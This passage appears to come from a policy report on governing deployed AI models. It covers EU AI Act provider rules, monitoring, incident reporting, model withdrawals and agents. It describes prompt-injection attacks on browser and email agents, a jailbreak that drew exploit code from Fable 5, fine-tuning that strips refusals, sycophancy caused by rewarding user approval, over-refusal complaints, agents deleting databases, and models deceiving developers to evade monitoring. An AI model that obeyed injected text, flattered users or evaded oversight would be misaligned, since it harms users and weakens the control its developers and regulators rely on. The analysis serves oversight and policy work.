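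Changing the assistant's purpose is the easiest way for the clinic to take on a provider's duties by mistake. An assistant that answers questions from leaflets is unlikely to be high-risk, but the Act's high-risk category includes systems that decide which emergency patients to treat first. If the clinic starts using the assistant for that, it becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even if it hasn't changed the model's weights. It would then need, among other things, technical documentation, a quality management system and a formal assessment that the system meets the Act's requirements.

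Few clinics could produce these without help from the original system provider. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the EU's July 2026 amendments require this help to include, where relevant, adequate technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing. But the original provider owes none of this if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. One sentence in the software firm's terms could therefore leave the clinic without this help. That is fair to a firm whose customer ignored a warning, but it does not help the patients.

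The amended article also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of the AI model inside it, setting out the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. The exemption for suppliers of free and open-source tools does not cover suppliers of general-purpose models. It is hard to see how a company that offers weights for anonymous download would sign an agreement with every firm that builds a high-risk product on them. The June briefing *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists the provisions on cooperation and written agreements among those that no institution had sought before the final negotiations, which may explain why this problem was left unresolved. The EU's AI Office may publish voluntary template terms for these agreements, and in late 2025 the European Commission was preparing guidelines on responsibilities along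 the value chain.

Builders have more time to prepare for the EU's high-risk AI rules because amendments have postponed them. The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). DLA Piper notes that the rules would in many cases have applied from 2 August that year. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for most stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national supervision.

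### One third of the original computing

Article 25 doesn't settle when someone who alters a foundation model becomes the provider of the altered model. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, this happens only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is that it takes more than one third of the computing that went into the original model.

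A common estimate of training compute is 6 × parameters × tokens of training text. The table applies it to two invented models, each trained on 15 trillion tokens, and to a developer who fine-tunes all of an existing model's weights on 100 million tokens of medical text.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 8 billion | 400 billion |
| Original training | 7.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP |
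| One-third threshold | 2.4 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP |
| Medical fine-tuning | 4.8 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP | 2.4 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP |
| Fine-tuning as a share of the threshold | 1/50,000 | 1/50,000 |

The share is the same for both because the number of parameters cancels out. To become a provider, the adapter would have to train either model on 5 trillion tokens, a third of the original text. The European Commission (2025) chose a relative threshold so that a model's size would not affect how much new data an adapter could use. An earlier draft had a fixed limit of about 3 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General Purpose AI Guidelines*. Under that limit, an adapter would have become a provider after training the large model on 1.25 billion tokens or the small one on 62.5 billion.

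Many providers keep their training compute secret. If the adapter doesn't know the figure and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP for any other. For both models in the table, this is stricter than the ordinary rule. The adapter of the small model would exceed the threshold after about 690 billion tokens instead of 5 trillion.

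A modifier that crosses the threshold becomes a provider, but for most models it must document only its modification and the data it used. If the original model posed systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too. The modifier must then notify the Commission and take on all the duties for such models, including assessing and reducing the risks.

A firm can also become a model's provider without modifying the model. Suppose a provider supplies a model outside the EU and clearly excludes its use in the EU. If a software firm nevertheless builds the model into a product and sells that product in the EU, the Commission would treat the firm as the model's provider. Application developers therefore need to read the geographical terms of a model's licence before building on it.

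### Small changes that remove safeguards

One objection to the one-third rule is that it measures how much computing a modification took rather than how dangerous the result is. Even the longest fine-tuning attack in O'Brien and colleagues' experiments used about one six-hundredth of the text needed to trigger the rule, and removing a model's refusals also takes little computing. Someone could therefore remove all of a model's safeguards and republish it without becoming its provider under the Commission's test.

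The Commission concedes that few modifications may currently meet its criterion. It describes the rule as mainly forward-looking and says it may change as the technology and the market evolve. It argues for a high threshold so that most people who adapt models can do so without a heavy regulatory burden. This argument is convincing for documentation, since adapting a model with a small medical data set hardly justifies new documentation for the whole model, but it doesn't address the point about safeguards.

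A better reply is that the original provider keeps its duties. If its model poses systemic risk, the provider must assess and reduce that risk throughout the model's life. The European Commission justifies moving duties to those who make large modifications partly by arguing that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such changes will affect systemic risk. By implication, the provider can foresee the effects of smaller changes, and fine-tuning to remove refusals is highly foreseeable. This works well for a hosted model, because the provider can refuse the fine-tuning job or test the result. A provider that publishes the weights can foresee the problem but can do nothing about it after release. Providers of models below the systemic-risk level don't have this duty.

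The rule also has some flexibility. The guidelines aren't legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission calls the one-third figure "indicative", so it could in principle treat a small modification as significant if the change sharply increased systemic risk. But the Commission's FAQ describes exceeding one third as the specific condition for becoming a provider, and an adapter would reasonably rely on that.

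The 2026 amendments contain a different kind of rule, which depends on what a system produces. From 2 December 2026, nobody may put a system on the EU market if its purpose is to generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban also covers systems that foreseeably and reproducibly generate such material because their providers haven't taken reasonable precautions. Somebody who fine-tunes an image model to generate such material and sells the result breaks the law, however little computing it took. Legislators could extend this approach to other harms, but only those they can define precisely, and "help with a cyberattack" is much harder to define than a type of image.

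For everything else, adapters could have a modest duty to rerun a standard set of refusal tests after fine-tuning and publish the results with the model. This would close much of the gap at little cost, without treating a small firm as though it had built the model. It would catch safeguards lost by accident, but it wouldn't stop anyone who removes them on purpose.

### Dividing the work at the clinic

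The table shows roughly how the guidance and the law suggest dividing responsibilities for an assistant built on open weights. It assumes that the assistant is not high-risk.

| Actor | Before launch | In use | Position under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Publishes limits, test results and warnings about fine-tuning | Accepts fault reports, releases corrected versions | Model provider, possibly exempt from downstream documentation |
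| Adapter | Screens the medical text, retests refusals and doses | Tells the provider about faults in the base model | Usually not a model provider, since it is far below one third |
| Hosting service | Checks the model's documentation | Monitors requests as far as contracts allow, removes faulty models | Not the model's provider merely because it hosts the model |
| Software firm | Restricts answers to the leaflets, tests real patients' questions | Reviews logs, corrects instructions, reports faults | System provider |
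| Clinic | Decides what the assistant may answer and who can switch it off | Collects complaints, removes personal details, informs the firm | Deployer |

The software firm already has a legal duty to ensure that patients are told they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. This rule has applied since 2 August 2026, as FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, explains. If the assistant were high-risk, the clinic would also have to follow the instructions for use, assign trained staff to oversee the system and report risks to its provider and the authorities.

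Suppose a nurse notices that the assistant has told three patients to double their next tablet after missing one. She switches it off, removes the patients' names, and sends the firm the questions and answers. The firm runs the same questions through the adapted model without its own instructions and gets the same advice, so the instructions aren't at fault. The adapter tries the original model, which answers correctly, and then finds an outdated leaflet in the text it used to adapt the model. It retrains the adapted model and warns its other customers.

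Each step depends on something the parties arranged beforehand. The nurse needs permission to switch the assistant off, the firm needs a record of which model version was running, and the adapter needs a list of its customers. If the adapter published its weights for anonymous download, it has no such list, and other clinics may go on giving the same advice. With a hosted model, the provider could correct the fault for every customer at once, but the software firm might be unable to trace its cause. The clinic's most useful precaution is a contract that states who will investigate a wrong answer, how quickly, and who will pay for keeping the assistant off during the investigation.

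## Monitoring, reporting and withdrawing a deployed model

The nurse caught the tablet error because she happened to see three similar answers. A provider that hosts a model for millions of people has records of far more answers, but it never sees the patient, so an exchange in which the assistant recommends a wrong dose looks like any other in its records.

### What a provider can observe

With hosted access, the provider can record each request, the account that sent it, the model's reply and any thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating from the user. It can also track an account for weeks and notice a sudden rise in blocked requests. It usually can't tell who wrote a question that arrives through another company's product, because everyone using that product, such as a clinic's patients, may share the company's account.

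Monitoring only works if the provider keeps records, which some customers dislike. Anthropic admits in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that its 30-day storage rule for Fable is a real drawback with customers, but says it needs the data to study jailbreaks. Customers can't avoid the rule by buying the model from another company. AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, says the later Fable 5.1 carries extra retention and safety-review policies whichever company offers it.

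Somebody then has to make sense of the records. Staff could read a sample, but people tell chatbots about their illnesses and marriages, and a sample small enough to read would miss a great deal. Anthropic's alternative is Clio, which Tamkin and colleagues described in 2024. Language models do the reading, and analysts see only groups of similar conversations:

1. A model summarises each conversation and leaves out names and other identifying details.
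2. Software turns each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups summaries whose numbers are close together.
3. A model writes a title and a description for each group, again without private details.
4. The system drops groups that come from too few people, and a further check looks for descriptions that could still identify someone.
5. Analysts browse the remaining groups, arranged from broad topics down to narrow ones.

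Anthropic has published findings from a million consumer conversations, which it analysed with Clio, its tool for finding patterns across conversations. Clio also helped it find a network of accounts producing spam to manipulate search engines. None of the network's conversations clearly broke the rules when read alone, so a reviewer looking at them one at a time would probably have passed them all.

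The minimum group size protects privacy but hides rare events. If five people in a million ask for help with a weapon, their conversations are either left out or placed in a large, harmless group about chemistry. This kind of analysis is therefore good at showing common uses and gradual changes, such as more people asking for medical advice. The provider still needs classifiers for rare and dangerous requests. Outsiders also have to trust the provider's account, because only the provider can run the analysis.

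Developers often have no record of how downloaded models are used. If a fraudster runs a copy at home, nobody else sees the requests, and a victim who receives the output can't reliably tell which model wrote it. Download counts help little because one download may serve a million people or none. In 2025 Partnership on AI found little evidence that anyone tracked how open models were used or shared that information. It suggested surveying downstream users and putting watermarks or other identifiers in a model's output, but a person who controls the weights can often remove the identifiers.

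### Four kinds of public report

In the same report, Partnership on AI set out four practices for telling the public what happens after a model's release. A year later, its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), which drew on more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports, rated 13 providers on these practices: Alibaba, the Allen Institute for AI, Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Stability AI.

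| Practice | What a provider would publish | Progress by the leaders | Progress by the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share usage information | Use by country, sector and purpose; products built on the model | Significant | Limited or moderate |
| Support research on effects on society | Measures of effects on jobs and the environment, and of synthetic content | Moderate | Moderate |
| Report incidents and policy violations | Safety incidents, broken rules, and what the provider did about them | Moderate | Limited |
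| Share user feedback | How people can complain, what they complain about, and what follows | Moderate | Moderate |

(Partnership on AI's summary gives both "limited" and "moderate" for the rest of the field on usage.)

The ratings measure progress, so a provider that published nothing in 2025 and a little in 2026 could score well. They still show that the public knows more than ever about what people use these models for and which jobs might change, but not how often the models cause harm. Providers report child sexual abuse material that users upload or generate, but nobody outside the companies knows how common other kinds of misuse are. Providers also collect feedback on security flaws more eagerly than on other safety problems, so someone who finds a jailbreak may earn a bounty, while a patient who gets bad advice may find only a feedback form.

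Incentives explain part of this. A study of how people use a model for work also advertises the model, but journalists and opposing lawyers can use a count of serious incidents against the company that publishes it. The first company to publish such a count would also look more dangerous than rivals that publish nothing. Partnership on AI lists this conflict of incentives among the obstacles, along with the practical problem that different organisations hold the relevant facts. The provider may lack data on how products use its model. The firm that makes the product has this data but may be unable to share it for privacy or competition reasons. Without agreed rules on who should report what, each can claim that reporting is the other's responsibility.

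Outsiders fill some of the gap with databases of incidents that users and journalists report. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the number of documented incidents is rising. The increase could mean that models are causing more harm, that more people are using them, or that more people know where to report incidents. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need the number of incidents per million uses, but companies rarely publish their incident or usage counts.

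### The fall in the Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measured disclosure more broadly, scoring 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Thirty-four indicators covered the resources behind a model, such as data and computing power; 30 covered the model and its release; and 36 covered its use and effects. Seven companies reported on themselves. For the other six, the researchers and an AI agent searched public documents. Two people scored every indicator independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then dispute their scores, which raised the scores by almost 10 points on average.

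The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41 (40 in the paper's abstract). IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14 each. Wan and colleagues conclude that the previous year's progress has deteriorated.

Much of the fall comes from a change in which companies they scored. Nine companies appear in both editions. The published scores allow a like-for-like comparison:

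| Edition and companies | Average score |
|---|---|
| 2024, all 14 companies | 58 |
| 2024, the nine companies scored again in 2025 | 55 |
| 2025, the same nine companies | 49 |
| 2025, all 13 companies | 41 |

The nine companies lost about 6 points on average. The other 11 points of the fall come from changes in which companies the index covers. Those that left had scored above average, and the four newcomers were DeepSeek, which scored 32, Alibaba (26), xAI (14) and Midjourney (14).

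The 6 points don't cleanly measure growing secrecy either, because the test changed. The researchers kept only 9 of the 100 indicators unchanged, adapted 36 from old ones and wrote 55 new ones, deliberately making some stricter. A company could once earn a point by describing its model as capable of "text generation". Now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained for. With so few shared indicators, nobody can say exactly how much of the 6 points comes from harder questions. IBM and the business-software company Writer still improved considerably despite the harder questions.

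Particular cases give better evidence of secrecy. The Israeli company AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024, but not in 2025. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) also reports that 74% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report in 2024, but only 30% did in 2025. Mistral and Anthropic both stopped submitting reports. Mistral's score fell by 37 points but Anthropic's fell by only 5, so stopping doesn't always lower a company's score much.

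For monitoring, the low scores on particular subjects matter more than the average. Companies earned 25% of the available points on usage data, 29% on impact and 43% on monitoring after release. No company published detailed figures on how much people used its main model. A company can score highly and still disclose little about actual use, because the new rules allow it to earn a point by stating that it lacks a piece of information and naming who has it. The company Writer got full marks on usage data, though it says it lacks information from its customers about how much they use its models and for what.

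### Incidents that the law requires companies to report

Two laws now require some developers to report the worst incidents to governments, though not to the public. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

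The law defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk turns into actual harm (the law sets the bar for such risks at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage, from one incident)
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
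- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Only the last kind of incident can occur before anyone gets hurt, and it is the hardest to detect because the developer has to catch the model deceiving it. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue can face a penalty of up to $1 million for failing to report an incident. From 2027, the state will publish yearly summaries without details of individual incidents.

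In the EU, providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The voluntary code of practice that accompanies the AI Act turns "undue delay" into deadlines, and the Act sets its own for high-risk systems:

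| Incident | Model with systemic risk (code of practice) | High-risk system (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days | No separate deadline |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health and most other serious incidents | 15 days | 15 days |
| Who reports | The model's provider | The system's provider |
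| Who receives the report | The AI Office | The national market authority |

These deadlines are for a first report, which can be incomplete. Under the code, the model's provider then sends updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The duty for high-risk systems will have little practical effect until the postponed high-risk rules apply, in December 2027 at the earliest.

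The tablet error would probably trigger none of this. SB 53 covers catastrophes and loss of control over models, the assistant isn't a high-risk system, and its base model may be far too small to count as a systemic risk. Even if the error put a patient in hospital, AI law alone might not require anyone to report it. There is a case for keeping reporting thresholds high, because an office that received every wrong answer from every chatbot would be overwhelmed. But regulators could learn most about ordinary products from serious accidents of modest size, and the information sharing that should cover those accidents is voluntary.

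### Choosing a correction

A provider that learns of a problem has to respond, and switching the model off is the most drastic option. Joe O'Brien, Shaun Ee and Zoe Williams set out the range of responses in *Deployment Corrections* (2023), drawing on how companies respond to cyberattacks. Each option works only if the provider has prepared for it.

| Correction | Example | What has to exist beforehand |
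|---|---|---|
| Restrict users | Block certain accounts, or admit only approved ones | Reliable information about who the users are |
| Limit the amount of use | Cap the number of requests per hour | A way to measure use and spot people who split it over several accounts |
| Restrict abilities | Filter answers, or disconnect the model from the web | Functions that staff can switch off separately, and tests of the reduced model |
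| Restrict purposes | Forbid medical uses | Contracts that allow this, and a way to notice breaches |
| Shut the model down | Withdraw it from all products or, in the extreme, delete it | A replacement, and a person with the authority to decide |

"Deployment Corrections: An Incident Response Framework for Frontier AI Models" divides the response to a dangerous deployed model into preparation, monitoring and analysis, carrying out the correction, and recovery. It mainly advises developers to keep control over access to their models, set up a team for such emergencies, and get customers to agree in advance that a model may change or be withdrawn at short notice. The proposal covers only hosted models.

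The smaller corrections are valuable because a provider will hesitate to use the largest. Staff with ambiguous evidence will tend to wait if their only other option is to cut off every customer. If they can disconnect one function within an hour, they can act on a suspicion without interrupting the whole service.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI fully corrected a fault that no dangerous-capability test would have found. On 24 and 25 April it had released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The updated model was sycophantic. It praised poor ideas, validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI explained what went wrong in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

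The fault came partly from monitoring data. During post-training, a model gets a numerical reward for good answers, and OpenAI had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them. The company thinks the new reward, together with other changes that had each looked useful, weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

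The update had done well in the usual automated tests, and the small share of users who tried it seemed to like it. That trial couldn't have revealed the problem, because it measured user approval, which was roughly what had caused the problem. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process. It released the update because of the positive test and trial results, and later called this the wrong decision.

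OpenAI monitored early use over the weekend. Late on Sunday, 27 April, it changed the instructions that ChatGPT's model receives before each conversation, which quickly softened the worst behaviour. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The episode lasted less than a week, largely because the old version still existed and OpenAI controlled every copy of the new one.

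Afterwards OpenAI said it would treat behavioural problems, such as deception, unreliability and an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a release even when the measurements look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to human testers' impressions, run trials with volunteers before some releases, and announce small updates as well as large ones. It had not planned to announce this update in detail because it expected only subtle changes.

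These changes are sensible, and giving more weight to testers' impressions may be the most useful, since a company can write a test only for a fault it has already thought of. But the incident also shows a limit of relying on user ratings to monitor a model. Users complained loudly about absurd flattery, but a slightly less crude version might have kept its good ratings for months.

### Fable 5 loses its users for nineteen days

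In June 2026 an outside authority forced a withdrawal that the provider, Anthropic, thought unnecessary. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, alongside Mythos 5, the less restricted version for selected organisations. The timeline combines Anthropic's statements with Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) and uses Washington time.

| Date | Event |
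|---|---|
| 11 June, evening | Amazon calls US officials about a way its researchers had found to bypass Fable's safeguards |
| 12 June, morning | Officials spend hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model |
| 12 June, 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take down both models, according to a source at the company |
| 12 June, 5.21 p.m. | Anthropic receives an export-control order |
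| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Users lose access to Fable |
| 26 June | The government lets Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for some US organisations |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns on Anthropic's own services, with cloud companies to follow |

The order barred foreign nationals, whether abroad or in the United States, from using the models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. In the terms of *Deployment Corrections*, this was a restriction on users. The order did not require Anthropic to shut the models down, but it took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it blocked everyone.

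Few providers could have done better, since an email address and a credit card don't establish a user's nationality. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's client note, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls that do. Such controls would allow a narrower response next time, but would require collecting sensitive information about millions of people in case a government asks for it.

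### Was the risk real?

The Amazon researchers had prompted Fable to identify several software flaws, and it wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Axios' government sources thought this threatened national security. An official said that no other company's model was as capable as Mythos, so a bypass mattered more for Mythos than for a rival model. Another source blamed Anthropic's attitude, saying the order would never have come if the company had fixed the bypass or paused access instead of dismissing the report as an isolated finding.

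Anthropic replied that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, which defenders do every day. It later tested other models on the same material and reported that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation, told Axios that the government's reaction seemed far out of proportion to the report's contents.

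If those tests are right, the marginal risk of the answers Amazon obtained was close to zero. During the suspension, an attacker could have used any of the other models. On this point the published evidence favours Anthropic, although Anthropic produced nearly all of it. (Its statement on the day of the order mentioned only minor, known flaws. The exploit code appeared in its account at the end of June.)

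It is harder to judge what else the same technique could have obtained. Even if the answers it obtained were harmless, it still got past the safeguards. Anthropic says the answers were to requests within a "safety margin", which its classifiers block as a precaution although they are probably harmless. A bypass that reaches only these requests is much less serious than one that unlocks real attacks. The government published no evidence that the technique went further, and its order gave no details. Outsiders can't rule out that officials knew more, but they have no reason to assume so.

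The dispute was so hard to settle partly because developers and governments had no agreed way to grade a jailbreak. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, Anthropic has since proposed scoring each one on four questions:

- How far does it take the user beyond what existing tools can do?
- For how many different kinds of attack does it work?
- How little effort does it take to turn it into a real attack?
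- How easily can other people find or obtain it?

Amazon's technique would get a mixed score. It would rate as less serious on added ability, if Anthropic's comparison holds, but more serious on effort, because Anthropic itself described the technique as simple. The two sides disagreed about how many attacks it worked for. A common scale wouldn't have settled that, but with one, both sides would have known which experiment to run first. The proposal also doesn't say what score justifies a recall, and it would help to decide that in advance. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks, Anthropic promises only to start adding preliminary safeguards as soon as it has confirmed the severity.

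Anthropic doesn't object to governments blocking unsafe models, but it wants a process set by statute, with clear rules and technical evidence. It argues that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would halt nearly all new releases, since every provider's safeguards have such gaps. One person told Axios that the order amounted to a licensing regime, because no company would now risk a quarrel with the White House. The executive order signed ten days earlier had expressly created no licence. A written rule would be better, because companies can't tell what would satisfy a rule they have inferred from one emergency.

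### What the new classifier fixed

To get the controls lifted, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique described in the report in over 99% of cases. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's testing centre found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If they did find the old safeguards that strong, it is hard to see why the controls were needed for nineteen days, but Anthropic is the only source for the researchers' view.

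The figure of 99% applies to one known technique. It says little about the next one, and nobody should read it as a general measure of safety. The price was more false alarms in routine coding and debugging, and Anthropic didn't publish how many. Users had already complained that Fable refused too much. After its return, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, some reported tighter restrictions on coding and refusals of basic biology questions. (Anthropic had blocked most biology questions since the launch, so the new classifier probably explains only the complaints about coding.)

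Anthropic itself described the behaviour it blocked as ordinary defensive work. If so, the fix made the product worse for defenders and barely hindered attackers, who could use another model. It may still have been worth doing, since it ended the suspension. Anthropic also opened a bounty programme for cyber jailbreaks in Fable and began setting up a team to monitor reports around the clock. Those two measures seem more likely than a classifier built for this incident to shorten the next emergency.

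### What a withdrawal costs customers

The suspension also affected people who had no contract with Anthropic. Vercel, which gives software developers access to many companies' models through one gateway, had to cut off Fable for all its users. It told them it didn't know if or when the model would come back, according to Devtake's *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public*. Security teams that had been using Mythos 5 to find flaws in critical systems lost it for at least two weeks. Only some American organisations got it back on 26 June, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* described the EU's access as still unclear on the day Fable returned.

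The damage could have been much worse. Fable had been public for three days, so few companies can have built much on it, and Anthropic's other models kept working. Withdrawing a model that had been in use for two years would cause more disruption.

If the clinic's assistant normally answers 200 questions a day and stays off for 19 days, up to 3,800 questions could go to the reception desk instead. At four minutes each, that would be more than 250 hours of work. The software firm could switch to another model within minutes, but it wrote and tested its instructions for the old one. The new model may handle questions about missed tablets differently, so using it untested could be more dangerous than having no assistant.

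Some users become attached to a model, so withdrawing it does more than inconvenience them. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and many people protested that they missed the older model's warm manner. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days. OpenAI had toned down the same model's flattery in April, and users' attachment to the model made it harder to withdraw.

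This dependence is itself a safety problem because it makes every correction more disruptive. A provider or regulator that knows a shutdown will close hospital help desks has a strong reason to wait for better evidence. Customers can reduce the disruption themselves. The software firm could keep a second model from another provider ready, run the clinic's test questions through it after every update, and set the assistant to show the leaflets and a telephone number if both models fail. An open-weight model on the firm's own machines would be a particularly good backup because no provider could switch it off, but the firm would have to do all the monitoring itself.

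## What changes when models act as agents

When the clinic's assistant recommends a wrong dose, a person still has to read the answer and take the tablet, so a nurse or a doubtful patient may catch the error. An AI agent often acts without a person checking its output first. In an example from Partnership on AI's *Agents of Change*, a faulty chatbot only lists the wrong restaurants, while a faulty agent books one before the user notices the error. Partnership on AI's 2023 guidance assigned models that act directly in the world to its strictest class, but providers developed most of their safety practices for models that answer questions.

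### How an agent works

Take an agent that books and pays for travel. A user asks it to arrange a three-night trip to a conference in Lisbon for no more than €900. Ordinary software then runs a loop:

1. The software sends the model the user's request, a list of available tools, and a record of the work so far.
2. The model makes or revises a plan and names the next tool, along with the inputs, such as a flight search for 3 March.
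3. The software runs the tool. The model only produces text, so it can't contact the airline by itself.
4. The software adds the result to the record and returns to the first step, until the model reports that it has finished or a limit stops the loop.

The trip might take fifty rounds of searching, opening pages, filling in forms and paying.

This is a problem for safeguards that examine content. A classifier can detect instructions for making a weapon because the text itself is dangerous. But whether "Pay €640 to this airline" is harmful depends on whether the user wants the flight, so a safeguard has to compare the action with what she authorised.

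The loop also lets outsiders influence the agent, because a web page that the agent opens becomes part of the model's input, alongside the user's request. The model may obey instructions that someone has hidden in the page, an attack called prompt injection. *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) describes a hidden instruction that sent Comet, Perplexity's browser agent, to a user's banking site to extract login details. An attacker could also exploit a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending an email with instructions for the agent to pass on the user's private files, without the user having to click on anything.

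Whether such an attack does damage depends as much on the agent's permissions as on its model. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, calls the set of actions open to an agent its action space. An agent that can only search for flights may follow the same hidden instruction as one that can also pay, but it can't spend money. Agents have already deleted live databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records by mistake, which they could do only because somebody had given them the tools.

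### Errors over fifty steps

Small error rates add up over a long task. If each step succeeds with probability *p* and errors are independent, all *n* steps succeed with probability *p<sup>n</sup>*. At 99% reliability per step, an agent completes a fifty-step task without an error only about 60% of the time (0.99<sup>50</sup>).

| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
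| 95% | 60% | 8% | Below 0.01% |
| 99% | 90% | 60% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |

Real agents often do better than this because they can notice a failure and try again. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports that on the SciCode and CORE-Bench benchmarks, almost every run included at least one failed tool call, even when the agent completed the task. If the travel agent repairs four out of five errors, its effective error rate falls to 0.2% per step, and about 90% of trips succeed.

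An agent's errors aren't independent either. If it misreads a conference date, it may then book the flight, hotel and airport transfer for the wrong week. Each booking goes through, so none triggers a retry.

A success rate also doesn't distinguish a harmless failure from a serious one. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* points out that benchmarks for web agents give a score of zero both to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks the user's credit card details while attempting the task.

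### From reading tools to acting tools

Agents' tools have shifted quickly towards action. Stein, of the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, collected 177,436 public tools created between November 2024 and February 2026. All used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside software. Stein sorted them into perception tools, which read data; reasoning tools, which analyse it; and action tools, which change something outside the agent, such as by editing a file or sending an email.

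Action tools rose from 27% of usage to 65% over those sixteen months. General-purpose tools, such as those that let an agent operate a browser or computer, drove the increase. They are harder to assess than narrow tools because an agent with permission to click anywhere on a screen can also click "buy" or "delete".

"Usage" here means downloads, which Stein had for 3,854 of the MCP servers, the small programs that package the tools. The study doesn't show whether anyone ran a tool after downloading it, and it leaves out private tools that companies build for themselves. The direction of the change is convincing, but the 65% figure doesn't measure how much of agents' work consists of actions.

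Most of this activity was still in software development, which accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of server downloads. Most action tools were for medium-stakes tasks, such as editing files, but tools for financial transactions were growing fast. Agents were also helping to make tools for other agents. The share of new MCP servers that showed signs of AI assistance rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026.

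Counting the tools available to agents can give regulators early warning. An unofficial tool for Google Calendar appeared on GitHub in December 2024, four months before Anthropic added one to its chat service and eight months before OpenAI did. Stein tested the method on payment tools with the UK's financial authorities.

### What researchers wanted and what developers disclose

Researchers had identified most of these problems before agents were widely used. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, published in 2023 by Alan Chan and colleagues, described agency as a matter of degree. A system is more agentic if it can pursue a goal without detailed instructions, affect the world without a human in between, and plan over long periods. That December, OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* proposed practices for developers and users, including checking that an agent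 suits its task, requiring approval for consequential actions, making its activity readable, monitoring it automatically, and keeping a way to shut it off.

Chan and colleagues turned to the question of who can see what agents do in *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024). They proposed three measures:

- An agent identifier tells an airline or another outside party that it is dealing with an agent.
- Real-time monitoring oversees the agent's activity as it happens, either by software or by people.
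- Activity logs record some of the agent's inputs and outputs, so that investigators can trace the cause of a failure later.

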